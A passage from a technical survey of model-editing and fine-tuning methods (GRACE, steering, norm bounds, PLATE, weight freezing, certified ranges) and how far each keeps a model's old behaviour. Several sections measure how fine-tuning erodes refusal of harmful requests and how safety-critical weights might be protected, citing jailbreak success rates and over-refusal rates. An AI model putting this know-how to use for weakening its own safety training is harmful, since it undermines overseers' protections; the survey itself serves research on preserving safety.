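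Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. One table gives directly changed models a recoverability of 10% to 40%, although the text puts it at zero, and the table includes a 7-billion-parameter model that the setup does not mention. Another table lists a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) of 9.63, although Konduru correctly gives its maximum as log 2, about 0.69. The argument for exact detachment does not depend on these figures. But as Konduru states, being able to remove an adapter does not make it correct or harmless while it is attached.

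### GRACE, a lookup table inside the network

A gate can keep the core's computation for some inputs while the update stays in place for others. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, built such a gate for correcting a deployed model's mistakes one at a time. GRACE attaches a table to one layer of a frozen model. Each entry has three parts:

- a key *k*, the activation that entered the layer when the model made the mistake;
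- a value *v*, a trained vector that replaces the layer's output;
- a radius *ε*, the distance from the key within which the replacement applies.

For a new input, GRACE takes the activation *h* that enters the layer and finds the nearest key *kᵢ*. Then

layer output = vᵢ if |h − kᵢ| < εᵢ, and f(h) otherwise

where *f* is the frozen layer. In the second case every later layer also receives what it would have received in the core, so the output is identical.

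When someone reports a mistake and supplies the right answer, GRACE updates the table by comparing the new activation with the nearest key. Every new key starts with a standard radius unless it is close to an old one.

- **Add.** If the distance exceeds the nearest key's radius plus the standard radius, GRACE creates a new entry and trains its value by gradient descent until the model gives the right answer.
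- **Expand.** If the new activation is closer than that and needs the same answer as the nearest key, GRACE adds the standard radius to that key's radius and creates no entry.
- **Split.** If it is closer but needs a different answer, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates and the standard radius is 1. A museum's chatbot has two corrections. Key A, at (0, 0), comes from "When does the museum close?" and its value produces "six". Key B, at (4, 0), comes from "Where is the museum?" and produces "Leeds". Three questions arrive:

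| Question | Activation | Distance to A | Distance to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the museum's closing time?" | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.67 | 3.41 | Value A, "six" |
| "How late can I visit the museum?" | (1.5, 0.8) | 1.70 | 2.62 | Gate shut, the core's old answer |
| "Where is the theater?" | (4.6, 0.6) | 4.64 | 0.85 | Value B, "Leeds" |

The gate handles the first question correctly. For the second, the model gives exactly the core's output, which is the wrong closing time. The third question is unrelated to either correction, but it is worded like one of them, so the model answers with the museum's address.

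Suppose the operator now corrects both errors. The second question needs the same answer as key A and lies within 1 + 1 = 2 of it, so GRACE expands A's radius to 2. The third question needs a different answer than key B, so GRACE adds a key at (4.6, 0.6) and sets the new key's radius and B's to 0.42.

A later correction can undo an earlier one. If the operator then reports a mistake at (−1.5, 0) that needs a different answer from A's, the split rule cuts A's radius from 2 to 0.75. The question about visiting late, at a distance of 1.70, now falls outside that radius, so the model gives the wrong closing time again.

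The table can stay small. Hartvigsen and colleagues used 137 keys to make 1,000 corrections to a 60-million-parameter question-answering model, and the table contained 0.35% as many numbers as the model. An operator can inspect the entries, delete one, detach the table, or log whether the gate opened on each request. For requests where it stayed shut, earlier test results for the core still apply, and no locality score is needed to establish this.

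### Distance between activations is not difference in meaning

The exact guarantee covers only inputs outside every radius, and inputs unrelated to a correction can still fall inside one. Hartvigsen and colleagues also used GRACE on a small classifier of US Supreme Court decisions. After 381 corrections, the classifier's accuracy on 914 documents from its original test data had fallen from 99% to 81%. Because the core was frozen and a shut gate changes nothing, the gate must have opened on at least about 18% of those documents. Fine-tuning the same layer instead lowered accuracy to 52%.

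Li, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Consecutive Batch Model Editing with Hook Layers*, measured what happens when the standard radius grows. They made a sequence of factual edits from CounterFact to two models and tested rewordings of the edited facts and unrelated prompts:

| Radius | GPT2-XL, rewordings answered as edited | GPT2-XL, unrelated predictions kept | GPT-J, rewordings answered as edited | GPT-J, unrelated predictions kept |
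|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 93.7% | 0.7% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 56.6% | 5.0% | 93.2% |
| 30 | 83.9% | 7.4% | 31.3% | 58.9% |

At every radius, the model gave the new answer to every edited prompt in its original wording. With a radius of 1, GRACE behaved almost like the lookup table of exact questions described at the beginning. No tested radius brought both scores above 50% in either model.

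An example from CounterFact suggests why. One edit changes the answer to "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". The rewording, which begins "Where Danielle Darrieux is from", shares a name with the edited prompt. The unrelated prompt, "Michel Rocard is a native speaker of", shares its topic and calls for the same kind of next word. An activation reflects the name, the topic and the kind of word expected next, so the unrelated prompt can easily lie as close to the key as the rewording does.

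The best radius also differs from fact to fact, so *BalancEdit* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets it separately for each edit in models that answer questions about images. The radius is a weighted average of the key's distance to a reworded question with the same image and its distance to the original question with a black image. On the paper's harder test set, with the model MiniGPT-4, GRACE gave the edited answer for 28% of reworded questions and 29% of related images, and it kept practically all unrelated answers. *BalancEdit* gave the edited answer for nearly 100% of reworded questions and 76% of related images, but kept only 53% of unrelated answers. After 50 edits in a row on the same kind of question, it kept 46%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to collisions between keys.

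*LadderEdit* (2026) confirmed GRACE's weakness at a much larger scale. After 50,000 edits, GRACE still preserved unrelated behavior but scored 0.28 out of 1 on generalization. *LadderEdit*'s own method, which stores a compressed adapter for each edit, scored 0.84 on generalization and 0.98 on locality. The trade-off is therefore not fixed, and a better way of matching inputs to edits can improve both scores. But a locality score of 0.98 means that some unrelated outputs changed.

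Other gated editors store more than one vector per entry. According to *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), MELO retrieves a whole low-rank adapter by matching keys. *HoReN* (2026) describes WISE as writing its edits into a copy of one MLP matrix and leaving the original unchanged.

### How one open gate affects the rest of an answer

If the gate has stayed shut at every position of the prompt and the answer so far, all activations and next-token probabilities are identical to the core's. Once the gate has opened at one position, that opening can affect later tokens by two routes, even if the gate never opens again.

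One route is the text itself. If the edited model writes "six" where the core would have written "five", it then continues a different sentence. The other route is the cache, which saves computation by storing the keys and values that attention has already computed for each position (these are unrelated to GRACE's keys and values). A replaced activation changes the stored vectors in the layers above it, and every later token attends to them. So the rest of the answer can change even when the next token is the same.

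The cache can have a strong effect. In GPT-style models, GRACE replaces the activation only at the last token of the prompt. Hartvigsen and colleagues used it to correct whole sentences in GPT2-XL, and perplexity on those sentences fell from 132.7 to 7.1. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability the model gives each token, so that probability rose from less than 1% to about 14%. Perplexity tests feed the model the correct preceding words, so the gain on every word after the first can only have come through the cache.

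For two models that write whole answers, the divergence adds up token by token:

KL(whole answer) = KL(first token) + Σ average KL(each later token, given the text before it)

Suppose the core begins an answer with "Open" 90% of the time and "Closed" 10% of the time, and an edit reverses the two probabilities. The first term is then 1.76 nats. If the operator recomputes the cache with the core after the first token, the core generates the rest of the answer, so the later terms are all zero. The divergence over a 200-token answer is still 1.76 nats, but most users now read an answer that starts from the opposite claim. Recomputing the cache would also prevent GRACE from correcting whole sentences, because its influence on later words depends on the cache.

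A gate that operates on each token separately has more chances to open. Li and colleagues keep an edited copy of several MLP matrices and use it for a token when the copy's output differs from the original's by an unusual amount compared with the other tokens in the prompt. In GPT-J, 11% of the tokens in unrelated prompts went through the edited copy, or about one token in a ten-token prompt. If even one token does so, the prompt's outputs are no longer guaranteed to stay identical. Still, after 1,000 edits, the model kept 97% of unrelated predictions on ZsRE and 80% on CounterFact.

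### Gates that never close completely

Some recent designs replace the open-or-shut decision with a continuous one. *CLEAR* (2026) adds a low-rank adapter that teaches a frozen model to refuse harmful requests, and scales it by a number *g* between 0 and 1:

h′ = (W + g·ΔW)h

The system first runs the prompt through the core with the adapter switched off. A small network then computes *g* from the activations of three layers. *g* should be high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The same *g* applies to the prompt and every token of the answer.

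The last step in computing *g* is a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which approaches zero but never reaches it. At *z* = −5, *g* is 0.0067. In exact arithmetic, every prompt therefore receives some of the adapter, so the design doesn't guarantee exactly unchanged outputs for any input. Rounding might erase a small enough contribution, but training doesn't ensure that it will. A small *g* limits the change within a layer, which can at best give an approximate guarantee.

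The measured results also differ from the core's. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Test | Core | Adapter always on | Gated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeed (HarmBench) | 32.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 2.8% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 75.1% | 66.7% | 73.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8% | 64.2% | 63.6% |

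The gated model preserved most of the core's mathematical ability but lost slightly more of the core's general knowledge than the model whose adapter was always on. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the gated adapter was also trained with a different objective, using only harmful prompts.

In three Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the average *g* was 0.07 to 0.09 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. Either the adapter was applied nearly as strongly to safe prompts as to unsafe ones, or it was applied very weakly to both. At 7 billion parameters, the gap was 0.24.

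Setting *g* to zero whenever it fell below a cutoff of, say, 0.1 would make the model answer those prompts exactly as the core does. This would hold for the entire answer because *CLEAR* computes *g* once per prompt, so the gate could not open halfway through. But a safety adapter would fail if it preserved the core's response to a harmful prompt that scored below the cutoff, since the core complies with about a third of such requests.

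### Is activation steering local and reversible?

Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Researchers often obtain the vector by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another, for example truthful and deceptive statements. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering is a form of model adaptation that makes "local and reversible" changes without updating any parameters.

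Steering is reversible in the same sense as an unmerged adapter, because the core's computation returns when the operator stops adding the vector. But this doesn't set steering apart, since Ostermann and colleagues also rate prompts, soft prompts and LoRA as reversible. Among the methods they compare, only those that overwrite the model's own weights are not rated reversible.

By "local" they mean that steering intervenes at particular points inside the network and aims at particular behaviors. This does not guarantee behavioral locality, because a vector added on every input, like the trained biases discussed earlier, can change the output on any of them. Their evidence for specificity includes steered models that kept their scores on general benchmarks, but a model can keep its score even if many of its answers change. They acknowledge that one direction can affect several concepts at once,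 that steering may interfere with a model's safety training, and that steering by itself does not guarantee robustness or safety.

With a gate, a steered model's outputs could match the core's exactly on some inputs, subject to the same trade-off between covering rewordings and excluding unrelated prompts. To reverse steering in the middle of a conversation, the operator has to remove the vector, clear the cache, and recompute it with the core, because the cache still contains keys and values computed while steering was on. Even then, the steered replies remain in the conversation.

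## Protected weights, protected directions and bounds on output change

While an update is active, the model's outputs can differ from the core's, but some partial guarantees remain. The size of an update limits how much it can change the outputs. Some methods restrict the update so that it changes nothing for inputs whose activations lie in certain directions. Others freeze the weights that matter most for an old ability, or keep every weight within a range that provably preserves a minimum accuracy. So far, the proofs that yield useful numbers cover small networks, and the evidence for methods that work on whole language models is experimental.

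### How far an update can move the logits

If *h* is the activation entering a layer, an update *ΔW* adds *ΔW h* to the layer's output. The length of this change is limited by

‖ΔW h‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖h‖

where ‖ΔW‖ is the update's largest singular value. *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (2026) shows that no smaller bound holds for all activations of a given length, because *h* can always point in a direction that reaches it.

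Suppose a change of length 1 in this layer's output can move any logit by at most *K*. Then no logit moves by more than *K*·‖ΔW‖·‖h‖. If every logit moves by less than half the margin between the highest and second-highest logits, the top token stays the same, because its logit falls by less than half the margin and every other logit rises by less than half. *FragileFlow* (2026) relies on this condition.

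For an update with ‖ΔW‖ = 0.01 and an activation with ‖h‖ = 50, the layer's output moves by at most 0.5. What this means for the top token depends on *K*:

| K | Largest possible change in a logit | Margin that keeps the top token safe | Top token's probability relative to the runner-up at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | More than 1 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 50 | More than 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ times |

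At *K* = 1, the guarantee covers every token that is clearly ahead of its rivals. At *K* = 100, it covers practically none.

A deep network can easily have a large *K*, because the factors for the later layers multiply. If each of 32 layers can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.2, *K* is about 340. *FragileFlow* calls this kind of bound "explicit but conservative". The output change reaches the bound only if the worst case occurs in every layer at once, which is unlikely. Even within one layer, the change is usually much smaller than the limit, because a random activation barely overlaps with the input direction of a rank-1 update. At width 4,096, the layer's output in the example above would typically move by 0.008 instead of 0.5.

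A bound on the change in the logits also bounds the change in the probabilities. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) traces a change through a transformer's blocks to the logits and then to the log-probabilities. If no logit moves by more than *δ*, no log-probability moves by more than 2*δ*. The token's own logit contributes at most *δ*, and the logarithm of the sum in the softmax contributes at most another *δ*. At *δ* = 0.5, every token's probability stays within a factor of *e* (about 2.7) of its old value, and the KL divergence from the core's distribution is at most 1 nat.

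The bound doesn't depend on the rank of the update or the number of trained parameters. A full-rank update of 0.01 times the identity matrix has the same bound as a rank-1 update with ‖ΔW‖ = 0.01. The norm used earlier, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, also gives a valid bound, but often a looser one. For 0.01 times the identity matrix at width 4,096, that norm is 0.64, while ‖ΔW‖ is 0.01.

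The bound can cover untested inputs. Many language models rescale each vector before it enters the attention and MLP blocks, to a length of about 64 at width 4,096 (apart from trained scaling factors), so ‖h‖ has an upper limit that holds for every input. If *K* also holds for every input, an evaluator could record the core's margins on a set of questions once and know which top tokens will stay the same after any later update below a given norm. A model that always picks the most probable token would then give the same complete answer to any question where every token's margin was large enough.

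*FragileFlow* also describes a tighter alternative, which measures how sensitive an output score is to the weights at one input and adds a term for curvature. The result holds only for that input and requires a known bound on the curvature near the current weights.

### Updates that ignore stored activations

The norm bound treats all activations of the same length alike. A trainer who knows which activations matter can restrict the update so that it has no effect on them. Cosentino (2026), in *PLATE*, gives the exact condition. Suppose the trainer has stored the activations that enter each layer on some old inputs, and allows only updates with

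ΔW h = 0 for every stored h

in every layer. On those inputs, the first layer produces the same output as before. The second layer therefore receives the same activations as before, its update also adds nothing, and so on up to the logits. The outputs on the old inputs match the core's exactly, however large the update is.

For example, suppose the stored activations are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The vector *v* = (1, 1, −1) is perpendicular to both, so a rank-1 update *uv*ᵀ doesn't change the output for either of them. It also doesn't change the output for (2, −1, 1), which the trainer never stored, because this is twice the first activation minus the second. For (1, 1, 1), *v*·*h* is 1 and the output changes by *u*. In this example, the update leaves the output unchanged only for linear combinations of the stored activations.

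In a transformer, every token of a stored text contributes an activation to each layer, and the argument holds only if all of these activations are protected. A layer of width 4,096 has only 4,096 independent directions, so a few thousand tokens could span them all and leave zero as the only permitted update. Practical methods therefore protect the directions in which the old activations are strongest and allow some change in the others.

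Cosentino also shows what this compromise costs. Let *ε* be the largest change in the outputs on old data, averaged over that data and calculated to first order, that a permitted update of norm 1 can cause. Under some assumptions about the curvature of the loss, the worst permitted update of small norm *ρ* raises the average loss on the old data by an amount between about

cρ²ε² and (β/2)ρ²ε²

where *c* and *β* depend on the loss. Halving *ε* thus reduces both limits by three quarters, but the lower one reaches zero only if *ε* does. Training on a new task need not find the worst update, so the actual loss may be smaller.

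### Guessing the protected directions from the weights

Developers who adapt a model often cannot obtain its pretraining data, so they have no old activations to store. *PLATE* estimates which directions to protect from the weights alone. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, each adapted layer uses

W′ = W + BAQᵀ

where only *A* is trained. *PLATE* computes *B* and *Q* once, before training:

- *B* selects the neurons that the update may change. They are the ones whose weight vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of many other neurons, since changing one of several near-duplicates should do little harm.
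- *Q* contains the input directions that the update may respond to. They are the ones to which the remaining neurons respond least.

The choice of *Q* is based on the idea that training aligns the weights with features common in the training data, so a direction the weights ignore should be rare in that data. Cosentino supports this with a theorem about a simplified linear network, but it remains an assumption for language models.

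The assumption can fail. Suppose the remaining neurons in a layer have weight vectors (3, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Neither responds to the third entry of the activation, so *PLATE* lets the update respond to it. If the third entry is zero on all old inputs, the update doesn't change the layer's output on them. But if it is often 5, the update will change the output on many of them. Finding out which case applies requires old data, as does calculating *ε*, so *PLATE* gives no number for how much a model can forget.

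In Cosentino's experiments, *PLATE* caused less forgetting than LoRA. After training on long worked solutions, Qwen2.5-7B gained about 13 points on mathematics with either method, but on IFEval, a test of following instructions, it lost about 16 points with LoRA and almost none with *PLATE*. A small network that learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9 lost about 26% of its accuracy on the first group with full fine-tuning, 7% to 9% with LoRA and 1.85% with *PLATE*.

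OLMo-2-7B learned much less with *PLATE* than with LoRA when it trained on general instructions with few trainable parameters. The Qwen comparison used the same learning rate for both methods. A lower rate might have reduced LoRA's forgetting, since Joshi and colleagues found that gentler settings can prevent much of the forgetting attributed to a training method.

### Freezing columns, rows or single weights

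A trainer can also make an update ignore part of its input by freezing chosen weights. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) adapted English-speaking OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to five languages that are rare in their training data, including Nepali and Igbo. Before training, they ran 500 English examples through each model and scored every weight by its absolute value times the size of the activations it multiplies. Each column of a weight matrix holds all the weights for one input feature, so they added up the scores in each column and froze the half of the columns with the highest totals.

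A matrix with two inputs and two outputs shows how the shape of the frozen set matters. In each case below, the trainer freezes two of the four weights and changes the other two by *a* and *b*:

| Frozen weights | Added to the output for input (x₁, x₂) | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|
| First column | (a·x₂, b·x₂) | The update ignores x₁ |
| Second row | (a·x₁ + b·x₂, 0) | The second output never changes |
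| Top left and bottom right | (a·x₂, b·x₁) | Neither an input nor an output |

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the three kinds of freezing on the 7-billion-parameter model, using Igbo as the new language:

| Test | Original model | Columns frozen | Rows frozen | Single weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 67.5% | 67.0% | 54.8% | 45.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to GPT-4's | 32.6% | 25.0% | 11.3% | 7.7% |
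| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 79.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 65.7% |
| Safety tests | 85.1% | 85.1% | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| Translation into Igbo (similarity score) | 23.0 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 38.3 |

All three versions learned to translate into Igbo about equally well, but freezing columns preserved far more of the model's abilities in English. The paper attributes this to a frozen column leaving one dimension of the output unchanged. That is wrong under the paper's own definition of a column, because only a frozen row has that effect.

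A more likely explanation is that the frozen columns belong to the features with the largest activations on English text. If those features account for 99% of the squared length of an activation of length 50, the update acts only on the remaining part, which has length 5, and the norm bound falls to a tenth. Freezing random columns would not have this effect. Across all five languages, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores for chat and instruction following fell by an average of 5.9% with the chosen columns frozen, 18.2% with random ones frozen and 34.1% with nothing frozen.

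The protection is only approximate because ordinary activations also have nonzero values in the unfrozen features, so the update can affect any English text. The model's chat answers became noticeably worse even with the best method. Freezing more columns generally preserved more English ability but left the model worse at the new language.

### Can a trainer find and freeze the weights behind safety?

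If a model's refusal of harmful requests depended on a small, identifiable set of weights, freezing those weights might keep the model safe through later training. Two papers at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, seem to reach opposite conclusions about this.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, score each weight *θᵢ* by

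|σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ|

where *S* is the average probability, according to a judge model, that the answers to harmful prompts are safe. The derivative measures how quickly safety changes with this weight. The standard deviation *σ*, computed from the model's weights, is an estimate of how far training will move it.

To check the scores, the researchers added random noise to 1% of the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how often harmful requests from the HarmBench collection succeeded. Noise in the highest-scoring weights raised the success rate from 15.3% to 59.1%, compared with 15.6% for noise in randomly chosen weights. This is strong evidence that the high-scoring weights matter for safety.

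Qi and colleagues then trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores, for 1,000 steps, on news classification, medical questions or mathematics. For comparison, they also trained 10% chosen at random and 10% chosen by an earlier method that looks for safety neurons. The table shows the increase in successful harmful requests, in percentage points, across three models and all three tasks:

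| Weights trained | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 8.8 to 11.4 | 15.3 to 17.8 |
| 10% chosen by the safety-neuron method | 7.7 to 9.9 | 13.6 to 15.6 |
| 10% with the lowest scores | 0.1 to 1.1 | 1.7 to 2.0 |

The models learned the new tasks about equally well in all three cases. Qi and colleagues report that their method keeps the loss of safety within 1%. That is roughly right for HarmBench, but the loss on WildJailbreak was close to two points.

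In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether four published methods for finding a safety region find the same region when given different sets of harmful questions. The methods look for single weights, neurons, whole layers or entries of a LoRA adapter. They ran each method on ten sets of questions and divided the number of components found with all ten sets by the number found with at least one. This ratio would be 1 if all ten regions were identical.

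The ratio was between 0.28 and 0.72 for most combinations of method and model, and 0.01 for one. It fell to at most 0.37 when the researchers removed the components that also matter for harmless questions. They could not reproduce the method for finding layers.

These ratios make the disagreement look larger than it is, because they count a weight as shared only if it is in all ten regions. Suppose each region has 100 weights, 90 that are in all ten regions and 10 that are in no other. The ten regions then contain 190 distinct weights, so the ratio is 90 / 190, or 0.47, even though any two regions share 90% of their weights. The lower ratios after removing the shared components are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that few weights serve safety alone.

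Li and colleagues also found that the region depends on the kind of harmful question used to find it. In one model, adding a tenth set of questions from the same source as most of the others reduced the overlap by 3.3%, while adding a set from a different source reduced it by 23.7%. A region found with questions about weapons might therefore miss weights that matter for refusing to help with fraud.

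The two papers are compatible. Qi and colleagues froze 90% of the weights, enough to include many different candidate regions, so their method can work even if nobody can identify the exact boundary of a safety region. They also computed their scores with one collection of harmful prompts and measured safety on two others. Li and colleagues did not evaluate this scoring method or test whether freezing a region preserves safety. They say their results concern consistency and do not refute the methods' reported successes. The experiments with new languages are also consistent with this. Replacing the 500 English examples with others from a public dataset changed the test scores by at most one point, so different data can lead to equally useful choices of what to freeze.

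But neither result supports a guarantee. Qi and colleagues trained only on harmless data, and 10% of an 8-billion-parameter model is still 800 million weights, far more than in the adapters that have made models misaligned in other experiments. Each of those weights has a small estimated effect on safety, but the effects can add up, and the estimate is reliable only for small changes. Earlier results also conflict on whether freezing safety weights helps. Li and colleagues suggest that freezing could fail because other neurons might change during training and take over the function of the frozen ones.

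### Certified ranges for the weights

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) assign each weight in a small network a range and prove that the network keeps a minimum accuracy on an old task for every combination of weights within those ranges. The proof doesn't depend on the new data or the training method. After each training step, the system moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end. If a training step raises a weight to 1.5 and its range is 0.8 to 1.2, the system sets it to 1.2.

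The proof uses interval arithmetic, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. Suppose a classifier's input for a held-out comment is (2, 1). The weights for the correct label, "hateful", are (1, 1) and those for "harmless" are (0.5, 0), so the two logits are 3 and 1. If every weight may move by up to 0.2 in either direction, each logit can move by at most 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6. The correct logit is then at least 2.4 and the other at most 1.6, so no permitted update can make the classifier mislabel this comment. If the weights may move by up to 0.4, the correct logit can fall to 1.8 and the other can rise to 2.2, so the proof fails.

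The certified accuracy is the share of held-out examples that pass this check. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally, and it covers all permitted weights at once. A gradient method searches for ranges that are as wide as possible while the certified accuracy stays above a chosen minimum.

The examples are only a sample of the old task, so the guarantee for new examples needs a correction of

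√(log(1/β) / 2N)

where *N* is the number of held-out examples and *β* the accepted chance of error. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 3.9 percentage points. The correction assumes that the examples are an independent random sample of the old task and, in this simple form, that nobody used them to choose the ranges. Inputs from other sources have no protection.

The certificates in the experiments concern accuracy, so individual answers can still change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also allow other requirements. If an evaluator replaced the correct labels with the core's own predictions, the same calculation would give a lower limit on how often the updated model agrees with the core on the old task.

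The largest network they certified from end to end classifies handwritten digits and has only three layers, two of them convolutional with eight channels each. For harder images, they froze a pretrained network and certified only a small classifier on top of it. They did the same with language models in experiments on hate speech and the sentiment of reviews. The frozen language model turns each text into a fixed vector, and the certificate covers only the small classifier that reads this vector.

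The limits on size come from how the intervals grow. In a layer with 4,096 inputs of size 0.78, letting each weight move by 0.001 allows an output to move by up to 3.2. Depth adds to the problem because interval arithmetic does not track which values depend on each other. If a hidden value lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and a later neuron subtracts it from a copy of itself, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the weights in early layers get the narrowest ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in a deep enough network those layers become effectively frozen.

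The ranges can also be too narrow for a network to learn a new task well. In one test, the digit network reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. This rose to 73% when the researchers froze 82.5% of the weights and used examples from that task to choose which ones to leave free. Their certificates were usually well above zero but often far below the measured accuracy. Each further task narrows the ranges again unless the trainer has kept some old data.

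Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a developer could use certified ranges to let customers fine-tune a model without losing its alignment. A company that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers could enforce the ranges, but a customer who has downloaded the weights could ignore them.
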